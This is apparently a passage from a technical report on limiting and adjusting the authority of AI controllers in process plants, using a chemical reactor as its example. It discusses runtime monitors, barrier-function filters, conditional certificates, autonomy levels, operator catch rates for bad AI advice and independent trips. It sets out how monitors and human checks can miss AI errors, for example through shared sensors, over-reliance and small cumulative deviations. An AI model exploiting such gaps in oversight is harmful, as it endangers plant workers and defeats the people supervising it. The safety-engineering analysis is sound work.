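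On the reactor, the AI would be the complex controller and the old PID formula the simple one. Choosing when to switch is difficult. Suppose that above 100°C the jacket can no longer remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it, and that the AI's worst command heats the vessel by 2°C a minute. The monitor checks every 30 seconds, so the temperature may rise 1°C between checks. The water valve takes another 30 seconds to open, which adds 1°C, and the vessel warms a further 3°C before the cooling takes hold. The switch therefore has to happen at 95°C or below. If the engineers set it at 97°C, the reactor could run away even if the monitor and the PID controller both worked as designed.

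ISO/IEC make the same point about any system with inertia, that the monitor has to act while a safe state is still reachable. Temperature alone doesn't show whether the reactor can still reach a safe state, because unreacted liquid can collect at a normal temperature after the stirrer fails. The monitor also needs a limit on the amount of that liquid.

ISO/IEC describe three arrangements, which designers can use together. The first is to switch to a back-up without AI, which may be another controller or a safe action such as cutting the power. The second is to confine the AI to a safe range of actions. The third is to run several models and combine their outputs. ISO/IEC recommend making these models different from one another, for example by using separate teams, training data and sensors.

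A monitor can check the AI's inputs or its outputs. Checking each input against its usual range is not enough, because a temperature of 80°C and a nearly full vessel may each be ordinary even if no batch in the training data had both. Software can look for unusual combinations, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on it to detect inputs unlike the training data. An output check compares the AI's command with a known limit or with another model's output.

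The AI's own confidence is the weakest of the monitor's four measurements. ISO/IEC warn that classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence, and Adelard say that nobody should treat a confidence value as a probability or use it in a reliability calculation. Low confidence can still be a reason to withdraw authority from the AI, but high confidence is a poor reason to grant it more.

Adelard also doubt that a conventional back-up will usually be available, because companies tend to use AI for tasks that ordinary software does badly. They expect the monitor to hand over to a person instead. Ordinary software's poor performance matters less if the back-up only has to keep the plant safe, since the PID controller could run the reactor slowly and waste energy until the AI returned. A PID controller could not control the level in the chemical tank that Bye described, but the back-up there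 might be a valve that stops the inflow.

Instead of switching controllers, the monitor can correct each command. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes this for self-driving laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Its method, a control barrier function, uses a quantity *h* that is positive in safe conditions and zero at their edge. For the reactor, *h* could be 95 − *T*, where *T* is the temperature in °C. The filter lets *h* shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

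rate of change of *T* ≤ *γ* × (95 − *T*)

With *γ* at 0.1 per minute, the rule allows the temperature to rise by at most 1.5°C a minute at 80°C, 0.5°C a minute at 90°C and not at all at 95°C. If the AI requests a cooling flow that would break the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest flow that satisfies it. The AI's authority shrinks gradually as the reactor warms, without a sudden change of controller.

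The mathematical guarantee holds only if the model of the reactor is accurate and the cooling is strong enough to carry out the correction. A failed pump breaks the second condition, whatever the filter calculates. ISO/IEC also warn that if crude limits are too tight, the AI does little more than follow them, and the company gains nothing from having it.

### Certificates with conditions

Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) keep most of the safety analysis at design time. Experts check several versions of a safety guarantee in advance, each with its own conditions, and the equipment selects among them during operation. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a tractor and a baler, a towed machine that gathers cut hay into bales. The baler can control the tractor's speed and steering, but the two may come from different manufacturers who have never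 tested them together.

One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself from a standstill. The analysis requires level d on agriculture's counterpart to the SIL scale near houses, where people are close by more often, and level c elsewhere. The baler therefore has three possible guarantees. The strongest permits full automation everywhere, and the middle one permits it only in certain areas. The weakest, which is always available, rules out automatic steering and starting from a standstill. When the farmer connects the machines, each checks its own conditions and reports what it can guarantee, and the baler computes the strongest overall guarantee from these reports.

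Each guarantee depends on a formula made of yes-or-no conditions. For the reactor, one might be:

10% authority = trip connected AND probes agree AND operator at desk AND familiar materials

Four yes-or-no conditions have only 16 combinations, so engineers can examine every one before start-up. Ten conditions have 1,024, which a computer can check in full. This is why Schneider and colleagues, in their 2024 overview, think engineers can build this kind of assessment to a high safety standard without much trouble.

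It is harder to be sure that the conditions are true. The tractor would use satellite positioning and a map to decide whether level c is enough. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that such a check "needs to be safe in its own right", but they assume that it can be. If the map left out a new playground, the logic would work as designed but select the wrong guarantee. The reactor's "familiar materials" condition has the same weakness, because a supplier may change an impurity without telling anyone.

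### Estimating risk from moment to moment

A yes-or-no condition treats a slightly unusual batch and a very unusual one alike. Dynamic risk assessment instead recalculates risk as the situation changes. *SINADRA* (2020) introduced such a framework for automated vehicles, because designers otherwise have to assume the worst about a vehicle's surroundings. The framework uses knowledge of what tends to cause dangerous behaviour, so its risk estimate can rise before the behaviour begins.

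Reich and Wellstein later turned the framework into open-source software that classifies the traffic situation and predicts what other drivers intend. It uses these predictions to generate a range of possible paths and rate the risk. The predictions come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. In a driving simulator demonstration, the software estimates the risk that the car in front will brake.

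A small calculation shows how the same method might work on the reactor. Suppose the stirrer fails in one batch in 1,000, and that its motor then draws an unusually low current in 90% of cases. The current also looks low in 1% of normal batches. After a low reading, the probability that the stirrer has failed is:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.083

The reading raises the probability from 0.1% to about 8%, so the AI loses its authority if the company's threshold is 5%. But if low readings occur in 2% of normal batches instead of 1%, the probability rises only to 4.3% and the AI keeps its authority. The monitor does this calculation at runtime with numbers that people estimated at design time, and a modest error in one of them can reverse the decision.

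*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) builds on the bow-tie diagram, which process engineers already use. The diagram puts a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards along the lines between them. The method estimates risk from these relationships and the current state of the system and its surroundings. This is close to a live version of the reactor's risk calculation, so it may suit a chemical plant better than a method built around traffic.

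The demonstrations so far come from vehicles and robots. Hartsell and colleagues simulated a road vehicle and an underwater vehicle. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* describes a project that uses both simulation and an autonomous shuttle bus. These demonstrations test whether the software can estimate risk and improve a vehicle's performance, so they are not evidence that changing an AI's authority reduces accidents at a chemical or nuclear plant.

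Physical trials matter because a design can look better in simulation than it is. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris, with 20 formal requirements covering, for example, where and how hard it grips. When researchers deliberately introduced faults, runtime monitors detected them. But tests on real hardware also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

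### Earning more authority

The schemes described so far respond to conditions that may last minutes or hours. An AI's authority can also depend on its record over weeks or months. *Safe-SDL* sets out six levels for automated laboratories:

- Level 0: people keep full control and the AI advises.
- Level 1: a person approves each step.
- Level 2: the AI carries out experiments while a person watches continuously.
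- Level 3: the AI works alone within strictly defined conditions, with a person on standby.
- Level 4: the AI works alone for long periods, with occasional checks.
- Level 5: the AI is fully independent, which *Safe-SDL* regards as unachievable at present.

An AI moves from level 2 to level 3 after enough operations, "typically hundreds", without an incident. It automatically moves down if there is a safety incident or it exceeds a limit. It can advance again only after people have found the root cause and verified the correction.

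The calculation that gave the number of tests for an AI trip also gives an upper limit on the failure probability after a clean record, and its standard shortcut is the rule of three. After *n* operations without a failure, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. This limit is about 0.01 after 300 operations and 0.001 after 3,000.

Whether a failure probability of 0.01 is good enough depends on how often the AI acts. A laboratory that runs 20 operations a day would collect 300 successes in 15 days, but at that failure probability it could expect an incident every five days. To support a claim of less than one incident a year, it would need about three years without one. By the same arithmetic, the company would need about 30 years of failure-free reactor operation, or one year at each of 30 identical reactors, to support the conventional figure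 of 0.1 dangerous failures a year for an AI controller.

The rule also assumes that the company fixes the number of trials in advance. An AI with a true failure probability of 0.01 has about a 5% chance of completing 300 operations without a failure. If the laboratory restarts the count after each failure and changes nothing else, the AI will eventually complete 300 in a row by luck, after about 1,900 operations on average. The scheme therefore depends on the requirement to find and correct the root cause. But if the correction involves retraining the model, the earlier successes belong to a different version. Adelard note that an update can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change, so the count should restart from zero.

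The trials must also be independent and representative. Running one recipe 300 times reveals little about a new one. At level 2 a person is watching, and an experiment that person rescued shouldn't count as a success for the AI. If the laboratory records only incidents, it will miss these rescues, which are the best evidence of what would happen at level 3.

What counts as a success is not always clear either. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended chemical. The first analysis could not distinguish the two, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was in immediate danger, but the faulty step would have looked like a success in the laboratory's own records. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

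The proposal has little operating evidence behind it so far. In its main chemical example, an AI planned to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300°C, the safety software rejected the plan, and the AI proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes instead. This shows how a check can stop a dangerous command, but the AI is neither promoted nor demoted. *Safe-SDL* defines useful measures, such as incidents per operating hour and the share of safe operations wrongly blocked, but it reports no values for them and leaves deployment results to later versions.

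### How reliable the monitor has to be

Critics can object that a company that doesn't trust the AI to detect its own limits must now trust other software, the monitor, to detect them. How strong this objection is depends on whether the monitor tightens or loosens the AI's limits.

Suppose the reactor's safety case shows that a 10% limit is acceptable in all conditions, and the monitor reduces it to 2% on bad nights. If the monitor fails, the AI still has no more authority than the safety case allows. In another plant, the safety case might support only 2% in all conditions, while the monitor permits 10% on good days. If that monitor wrongly classifies a bad night as a good day, it exposes the plant to a risk nobody has accepted. The second monitor is therefore part of the plant's protection, so the company has to assure it as such. If it runs in the basic process control system, the usual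 limits on credit for that system also apply.

The commercial appeal of changing an AI's authority during operation lies mostly in loosening the limits on it. Schneider and colleagues want to improve performance by replacing worst-case assumptions with knowledge of the actual situation. For example, fixed rules for the safe distance between cars can make an automated car overcautious because human drivers break them so often. They accept that parts of their scheme, especially AI-based risk estimates, might not meet safety standards. Safety then has to depend on a conventional last layer of protection. This is a sound answer, but it limits the performance gain, because the last layer must cope with anything the monitor might wrongly permit.

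Shared sensors can undermine a monitor even if its logic is perfect, just as they can keep an alarm silent. If the AI reduces the cooling because a probe has drifted low, a monitor that reads the same probe will leave it in charge. Suppose the AI makes one dangerous error every two years, and the monitor normally misses one in ten. It would let through 0.05 errors a year. If a fifth of the errors come from a bad probe that both systems use, the monitor misses all of those:

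0.5 per year × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 per year

Better software would barely help, because a monitor that missed only one in 100 of the other errors would still let through 0.104 errors a year. A separate probe would help far more, provided it did not drift for the same reason.

### Switching back and forth

A temperature that hovers around 95°C could make the monitor withdraw and restore the AI's authority every 30 seconds. Each change can disturb the plant. If the PID controller's total of past errors grows while the AI is in charge, the water valve may jump at the changeover. The standard remedy is to make the waiting controller follow the actual valve position so that it starts from there.

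A monitor can use separate thresholds for withdrawing and restoring the AI's authority, so that authority doesn't switch back and forth when a reading hovers near a limit. For example, it might withdraw authority at 95°C and restore it only after the temperature has stayed below 90°C for 20 minutes. Uncertainty estimates from AI can also trigger too many interventions. According to Schneider and colleagues, these estimates are often so high that a monitor would intervene too frequently, and one solution is to combine estimates from several moments.

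However, waiting for more evidence delays the response. If the reactor's monitor required four high readings instead of one, it would act 90 seconds later. The vessel could warm by another 3°C in that time, so the threshold would have to drop from 95°C to 92°C. Noise would cause fewer false alarms, but the AI would have a smaller temperature range in which to work.

### Who is in control

Changing authority can also cause mode confusion, in which the operator believes the automation is in one state when it is in another. An operator who has seen the AI correct small temperature rises all night may wait for it to correct the next one. If the monitor withdrew the AI's authority two minutes earlier, while the operator was looking at another unit, the AI will not correct it.

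Designers can reduce the danger by keeping the number of modes small, always displaying the current one and announcing each change with its reason. They could also make the operator acknowledge every change, but this adds a task at what may be the busiest moment. A better protection is to keep the operator's most important duties the same in every mode. If a high-temperature alarm always means the operator should close the feed, it matters less whether they know which controller is running. This approach fits HSE's demand that the response to safety alarms never vary.

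Problems with handing control to a person are harder to fix with a display. The monitor is most likely to withdraw the AI's authority when readings are strange or equipment has failed, which is also when an operator needs longest to understand the plant. The operator may also be less practised after long periods of watching. Schneider and colleagues describe the same difficulty with level 3 driving automation, where critics doubt that the car's sensors can see far enough ahead to give a driver time to take over. Schneider and colleagues consider it cleaner to take the driver out of the control loop completely.

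In the earlier example of the stirrer failure, the AI's warning left the operator too little time to stop the feed. A monitor that responded by withdrawing the AI and calling the operator would also be too late. If the monitor first stopped the feed and then called the operator, the operator could investigate without a deadline.

Engineers have used this order for a drone that inspects underground mines. Farrell and colleagues write that the drone has to cope with losing its signal in tunnels without satellite positioning. Its safety design relies on an automatic return, in which the drone retraces its path and lands, so nobody has to take over the controls during a failure.

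Automatically reducing the AI's authority can also remove a protection. After the stirrer failed, the AI's most useful action was to stop the feed on its own. If the strange readings triggered the monitor to reduce the AI to an adviser, the plant would lose that action when it needed it most. The monitor should therefore withdraw authority only for particular actions, as in the table of rules for the reactor, unless the back-up can perform the protective actions itself.

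### Verified levels and open-ended adaptation

These problems are manageable when the monitor chooses among a few levels that engineers have verified beforehand. They can test the AI under each of the reactor's four sets of permissions, then test the 12 possible changes between them, counting each direction separately, at different temperatures and stages of a batch. The conditions for changing levels may still be wrong, but the engineers will know every response the monitor can make to them.

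Safety is harder to assure when a system invents new levels or rewrites its own limits. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes traditional safety assurance as infeasible for systems that adapt or organise themselves, because it relies on a complete understanding of the system and its surroundings. ConSerts avoid much of this difficulty because experts define the certificates in advance. Adelard say that if an AI keeps learning in service, the company would have to show that every possible change in the AI's behaviour is safe, which they consider infeasible in most cases.

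A research laboratory exists to try new things, and fixed limits confine it to conditions that people have already studied. *Safe-SDL* therefore suggests that future laboratories might widen their own limits as they gain experience, with larger safety margins where less is known. It treats this as a research problem, because nobody could rely on the wider limits without a way to check that they had not increased the risk.

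A plant can get some of the benefit without letting the system change itself. The monitor could record where its limits most often restrict the AI, and engineers could study those cases away from the reactor. If the records showed that the AI regularly lost authority because of a harmless variation in one raw material, the engineers could test that variation, add it to the permitted range and install the new rule as an ordinary plant modification.

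## How much risk a person in the loop removes

All the approaches to classifying AI rely at some point on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. Advisory and human-in-the-loop systems get low autonomy grades because an operator makes the decision, and a monitor that withdraws an AI's authority may hand control of the reactor to the same operator. How much risk the operator removes depends on how often operators notice that the AI is wrong, and no autonomy level includes that rate. Process engineers have a figure for a related task, responding to an alarm, along with conditions for using it.

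### What the usual credit requires

The baseline calculation used the typical failure probability of 0.1 for the operator's response to the alarm. HSE accepts that a company may achieve a lower one if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reported that some companies count no risk reduction from alarms, while others claim a factor of up to 100. For the same reactor, alarm and crew, the first policy would give an estimate of 0.0005 accidents a year and the second 0.000005.

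Claims that an operator reduces risk by more than a factor of ten need more support. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats alarms with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1 as a separate class. Derbyshire (2023), in *The use of an Operator as a SIL1 component*, describes the minimum requirements that UKPIA, a UK refining industry body, drew up for counting an operator as part of a SIL 1 function to prevent tank overfilling. They cover system design, human factors, communication and alarm management.

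The figure of 0.1 has to cover more than the operator's judgement. *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* points out that the instrument must work, the alarm must sound and the operator must know what to do. Suppose that the sensor fails on 2% of demands, that someone has suppressed the alarm on 3%, and that the operator responds wrongly on 5%. The chance that the whole response fails is:

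1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 0.097

To earn a credit of ten, this operator has to respond correctly 19 times out of 20.

Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, sets out the conditions in the most detail. An operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, so Bridges, a process safety consultant, thinks companies are too reluctant to rely on people. His conditions are still demanding: the response must be independent of the other safeguards, the operator must be physically able to carry it out, and the company must test it and audit the tests.

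Bridges usually wants the operator to be able to finish within half the process safety time. He also wants that half to be more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if they have to go out into the plant. In the earlier example of the failed stirrer, the feed had to stop within ten minutes, so half was only five minutes and the company could not have claimed credit for the operator, with or without an AI.

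Operators also need practice, since they often have no time to look up a procedure when the alarm sounds. Bridges says this may take one drill per operator per alarm per year, at least at first. By the earlier arithmetic, 29 drills without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1. At that rate, a company with ten operators would need about three years to run 29 drills for one alarm. Operators who know a drill is coming will also probably do better than they would when an alarm is unexpected.

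Another of his rules, which matters particularly for AI, is that a company cannot assume that an operator whose error starts an accident will later correct that error. The tiredness, distraction or misunderstanding that caused the error may still be there when the alarm sounds.

### When one AI supplies both the picture and the advice

Suppose the reactor has an AI assistant that estimates the temperature throughout the vessel, summarises the alarms and recommends a response. The operator still makes every decision, but some of the conditions for the usual risk-reduction credit hold better than others.

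AI advice may make the time condition easier to meet. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* divides response time into time to decide and time to act, and good advice could shorten the first. But the operator saves most of this time by not checking the advice. Adelard ask whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to spot incorrect information, especially since a company may adopt AI to raise throughput or employ less skilled people. Either change would weaken the check that the company's safety argument depends on.

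A clear indication that the operator needs to act is harder to guarantee. Bye suggests AI that filters alarms as a possible remedy for alarm floods, in which operators face more alarms than they can read. If the filter hides the reactor's high-temperature alarm, the operator has nothing to respond to, so the operator's response can no longer be credited with reducing risk, even though the AI has made no recommendation.

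Training for a fixed response does not prepare operators for advice that varies. Bridges wants each alarm to have a troubleshooting guide that covers taking the immediate action, deciding whether the alarm is real, finding the cause, and fixing or bypassing the problem. Operators can practise those steps, but if they ask the AI assistant whether the alarm is real, the drill tests them together with that version of the AI, on that fault.

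Independence is the condition most likely to fail. If a temperature probe starts reading too low, the assistant may show the reactor as cool, describe the high-temperature alarm as false and recommend a faster feed. All three outputs agree because they depend on the same faulty reading. Markussen and colleagues point out that even the raw measurements may not be independent, since a software fault in the control system can affect both the AI's calculations and the readings on the operator's screen. They also say that a manual override running on the same hardware as the AI is not an independent barrier.

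This kind of failure also happens without AI. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. An accident diagram published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows that the alarm levels depended on the tank's automatic gauge. When the gauge's float stuck, it disabled those alarms too, so the operators had a plausible reading and no alarm. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the filling, but somebody had left it in the wrong position.

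A separate sensor and a fixed instruction can restore the risk-reduction credit for responding to an alarm, but checking the AI's advice is a different task. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, whereas a hazardous recommendation looks much like the hundreds of good ones before it. The 0.1 failure probability for alarm response is therefore no evidence that operators will catch nine in ten of an AI's mistakes.

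### Counting the recommendations that get through

Suppose that 1% of the feed-rate adviser's 1,000 recommendations a year are hazardous, instead of the 0.1% assumed earlier. An operator who catches 90% of these ten lets one through, while an operator who catches 50% lets five through. Two plants with the same model, screen and advisory label could therefore differ fivefold in the number of dangerous deviations caused by bad advice. Even the better operator lets through ten times as many as the baseline calculation assumed from all causes.

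The effect of a better AI depends on how the operator reacts to it.

| Hazardous recommendations a year | Share the operator catches | Number let through a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | None | 1 |

If developers made the AI ten times better and the operator stopped checking altogether as a result, one hazardous recommendation a year would still get through, the same as before. If the operator's catch rate fell only to 50%, half as many would get through as before. Complacency is therefore not a reason to prefer a worse AI, but a company estimating the risk with a better one cannot assume that the operator will still catch the same share of errors.

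A better AI also gives people less practice at catching errors. If five operators share the work equally, each sees two hazardous recommendations a year from the original AI, but only one every five years from the improved version. An operator could work for several years without having a good reason to reject its advice.

An annual average can also hide whether errors come singly or in clusters. If a drifting probe produces all ten hazardous recommendations in one night, an operator who accepts the first has no new reason to reject the second. A catch rate of 90% could then mean that the crew catches all ten in nine years out of ten and none in the other. The long-run average is still one missed recommendation a year, but in the bad year the feed rises repeatedly, with little time to recover between increases.

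Bridges's rule about repeated errors makes the result worse. Suppose the operator accepts a hazardous recommendation and the temperature alarm then sounds. If acceptance counts as the operator's error, the company should not credit the same person with a 90% chance of responding correctly to the alarm. A second operator with a separate display might justify some credit, though not if both operators consult the same assistant.

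### A published model

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, tried to calculate the combined risk from people and machines on a vessel that separates gas from liquid and can burst if the pressure gets too high. By "AI" he means the conventional control, alarm and trip systems, so his results do not describe machine learning. But they show that such an estimate depends strongly on the assumptions about people.

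An earlier analysis of the same vessel, which included no human action, gave a yearly failure probability of 0.000815. Wen first added people by layer of protection analysis. He assumed failure probabilities of 0.01 for the control system, 0.1 for the operator's response to an alarm, 0.01 for the safety instrumented system and 0.01 for a manual shutdown. Treating a deviation as certain, he multiplied the four figures:

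0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

He then used a Bayesian network, in which factors such as fatigue, time pressure and poor information could affect the operator's performance. Some of its probabilities came from databases and others from expert judgement. He used error probabilities of 0.2 to 0.3 for mental fatigue and 0.056 to 0.35 for time pressure and stress. The accident probability ranged from 0.0000076 in the best case to 0.00011 in the worst, or 76 to 1,100 times the result of the simple multiplication.

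Much of this gap could come from counting human intervention twice. The multiplication treats an operator's response and a later manual shutdown as independent, although the same tired or misinformed person might fail at both. Leaving out the manual shutdown raises the result a hundredfold to 0.00001, which is within the network's range.

Wen concludes that human participation does much to compensate for failures of the automation. His estimates of accident probability are lower than those in the original analysis by a factor of between 7 and 107. But the two studies use different failure data for the equipment, so not all of the difference comes from people. The reduction also depends on how reliable Wen assumed the operator to be, and the model cannot test that assumption.

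### Evidence from experiments

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic argument that operators will struggle to supervise automation. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, mainly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. People do both badly without practice. Drawing on earlier research into vigilance, she argued that even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Manual skills also fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be out of practice when they have to take over.

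Bainbridge's argument about decisions applies even more directly to AI advice. If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person cannot check each decision in the time available and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. Her paper is an argument and contains no measurements of how often operators miss errors.

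*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, combined 18 experiments that had varied how much the automation did. More automation clearly improved performance while the automation worked, and it tended to reduce workload. But it also made people worse at understanding the situation and at coping when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

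That boundary divides the advisory category. An AI that forecasts the reactor's temperature is on one side and an AI that recommends a feed rate is on the other, although both leave the decision to the operator. But the meta-analysis summarised results mainly by their statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the effects better than their size and gives no catch rate for the calculation above.

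Jamieson and Skraaning tested the same prediction with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. They did not find the expected trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance when the automation failed (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020).

Several differences could explain this. The students in most laboratory studies have just learned the task, so they have little else to draw on when the automation fails. Licensed operators know the plant, have written procedures and other instruments, and work in crews whose members can question one another. Researchers can also change the degree of automation by itself in a laboratory task, while in a realistic control room it is one of many influences.

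The disagreement could also be partly statistical. Licensed operators and full-scale simulators are scarce, so such studies tend to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 20 independent trials with wrong advice in each group. They would need about 200 to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, which would double the number of hazardous recommendations that get through. A realistic study can therefore rule out a collapse in performance much more easily than a moderate decline that still matters for the plant.

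A company should consider which kind of study its control room resembles. An experienced crew with separate instruments and time to think works in conditions closer to those in the nuclear simulator, while a newly hired operator who supervises several units through one AI display works in conditions closer to those in the laboratory. Companies that adopt AI to save on skilled staff are moving toward the laboratory conditions.

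Abbas, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, including Leva, tested an AI decision-support system with 47 participants on a simulated formaldehyde plant (*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control Rooms*, 2024). They collected data from eye-tracking, smartwatches, questionnaires and the simulator's records. In the scenarios tested, the system reduced the workload that participants reported and improved their awareness of the situation.

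These are real benefits, particularly during an alarm flood. But operators may feel less burdened because they have stopped checking, so the benefits do not show how often operators would reject a wrong recommendation. Evidence of this from process plants is thin. In 2026 Adelard still listed how to help operators detect AI errors as a subject for research, and Bye treated as an open question whether people who have only ever monitored a plant will be able to intervene.

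### Too much trust and too little

Operators can follow an AI when they should not (over-reliance, or misuse) or ignore it when they should follow it (under-reliance, or disuse). Adelard traces over-reliance to several causes, which need different remedies. Some users assume the AI has taken into account everything they can see. Others doubt their own ability to do a complex task. Users may also keep trusting an AI that once deserved it but has become less accurate as the plant changed, or has moved from easy cases to difficult ones.

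An operator at the reactor might learn to trust the AI adviser during a year of steady production with one catalyst. When the catalyst changes, the screen may look the same. Training the operator to be less trusting in general would not help much, because the earlier trust was reasonable. The operator needs to know that the current batch differs from the ones that trust was based on.

Like Feng and colleagues, Markussen and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping. They also think that fluent language can make a plan more convincing than it should be, and that people who get used to small mistakes in office software may carry that tolerance into dangerous work. These warnings are plausible, but they are based on wider research on automation rather than on measurements from oil platforms.

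They list restricting an AI to advice among the barriers that can prevent an unsafe condition, but this is in tension with their expectation that detection, especially by people, will in many cases be the main challenge in using AI safely. The restriction helps by giving people a chance to check the advice, so its strength as a barrier depends on whether anyone is able to do that.

Small errors are particularly hard to catch. If the adviser recommends raising the feed rate by 1% on 20 occasions, the operator may reasonably judge each increase harmless, but the final rate is 22% above the original. Markussen and colleagues note that even people who know the process well may not recognise a small deviation, which is dangerous if the plant runs close to its limits. Adelard point out that missing information can be much harder to identify than incorrect information, because the operator has nothing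 on the screen to question.

Too little trust is also a risk. Suppose an AI warns of an approaching runaway 50 times a year and is right once. An operator who ignores every warning makes the correct choice 98% of the time but misses the one real runaway. Adelard give a similar example, in which a sensor produces so many false positives that operators disregard a genuine alarm. They add that users may lose confidence in an AI after early mistakes on tasks they consider simple, even if it would do well on harder ones.

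An operator's rejection rate alone is a poor measure of how much risk the operator removes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a year, ten of which are hazardous. An operator who rejects 100 at random will catch one of the ten on average. An operator who rejects only nine, all of them hazardous, is a far better check, although a manager looking only at the totals might think the first operator is more careful.

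Explanations are often proposed to help operators decide when to trust an AI. Markussen and colleagues consider them important, but think deep knowledge of the process is usually far more valuable than knowledge of how the algorithm works. Adelard are more sceptical, saying that an explanation helps only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and that the current generation of explainable AI does not meet these conditions. Bye doubts that anyone can explain the inner workings of such systems, but thinks it might still be possible to give the reasons for a conclusion.

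These positions allow a modest kind of explanation that the operator can check against the plant. If the system recommends slowing the feed because probe 2 reads 4°C above probe 1, the operator can check whether the probes disagree, whereas a statement that the model is 93% confident refers only to the model. The probe readings could still be a wrong reason for the recommendation.

### What people notice that nobody specified

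The best argument for keeping a person involved is that people can respond to events the designers did not foresee, which holds even if they are poor at checking calculations. Bye argues that some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong and that surprising events will continue to occur, "so humans must be in the loop". An AI on the reactor receives the measurements its designers chose. An operator can act on signs that no one listed in advance, such as an unfamiliar noise from the pump, a contractor's work on the cooling main, or a colleague's remark that the last delivery of raw material smelled odd.

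Buncefield shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Staff knew that the gauge kept sticking and, according to the JRC diagram, used alarm clocks to time the filling of tanks. This check did not depend on the gauge, but it also let the depot keep operating with faulty equipment. On the morning of the accident, a driver smelled petrol and pressed the fire alarm. He had detected an overflow that the instruments missed, but too late to stop it. The alarm also started the fire pumps, and investigators later concluded that a spark from a starting pump had probably ignited the vapour.

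People can detect unexpected conditions that automatic systems miss, but they also need time to respond and an action that is safe in those conditions. Layer of protection analysis gives no credit for such unplanned detection, because nobody can define the task, train for it or test it. Unplanned detection still has some value, but a company should not use it to justify a particular figure for the operator's reliability.

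By the same argument, an operator who sees the plant only through the AI's summary has lost much of the independent knowledge that makes a person useful. Adelard say that operators can take responsibility for the AI's output only if they can do the task themselves, at least with conventional tools. They also want operators to challenge the system when they feel it is necessary, even if an investigation then finds no fault. On the reactor, this would mean letting the operator slow the feed on a suspicion, without having to prove the AI wrong or explain the lost production.

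Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could keep operators alert by giving them good and bad advice in random order. A safer version would use a training simulator, or a live system that blocks the planted bad advice before it reaches the plant. It would also measure the catch rate that the earlier calculations had to assume. If operators caught 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. At the lower end, about two of the ten hazardous recommendations would get through each year instead of one.

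The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including gradual changes and omissions as well as absurd feed rates. Operators might also check more carefully once they knew some of the advice was deliberately wrong, and the company would then have to keep planting errors for the measured rate to remain valid. The test could still cover only mistakes that somebody had thought to include.

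## Whether independent protection makes the AI's level unimportant

Operators miss some of an AI's mistakes, and a company rarely knows how many. The company can rely less on operators if separate, conventional equipment stops the plant whenever a measurement reaches a dangerous limit. The strongest version of this argument is that the AI can have any level of autonomy, because the protection works whatever the AI does.

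### The argument for relying on the trip

The reactor's trip closes the feed valve when its own probe reads too high a temperature. It works the same way whether a stuck valve, a tired operator or a neural network let the vessel overheat. An AI that controls many valves can issue far too many combinations of commands for engineers to study. But if every dangerous combination drives the temperature past the trip setting in time for the trip to work, engineers have to assure only the probe, the comparison with that setting and the feed valve.

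Companies already install trips to back up people and ordinary controllers, because neither is reliable enough alone. If an AI takes over their work and fails no more often than they did, the trip's task stays the same, whatever the AI's autonomy level.

In their report for Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, Markussen and colleagues describe four strategies that industries already use against faulty software:

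- Independent control functions take over when the normal ones fail and a complete stop would not be safe.
- Independent safety functions, which can overrule the control system, shut the process down.
- Operational restrictions limit the harm, for example by keeping people away from a dangerous area.
- Developers build the control function itself to a high integrity level, as they do for aircraft, trains and cars.

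Norway's oil industry combines the first three strategies. Markussen and colleagues think these strategies will often be a far easier way to manage AI than showing that the AI is safe in isolation. They think the case is strongest for automatic trips with their own sensors. If the measured values are enough to describe the safe operating range, a company may be able to argue that AI in the control system does not reduce safety.

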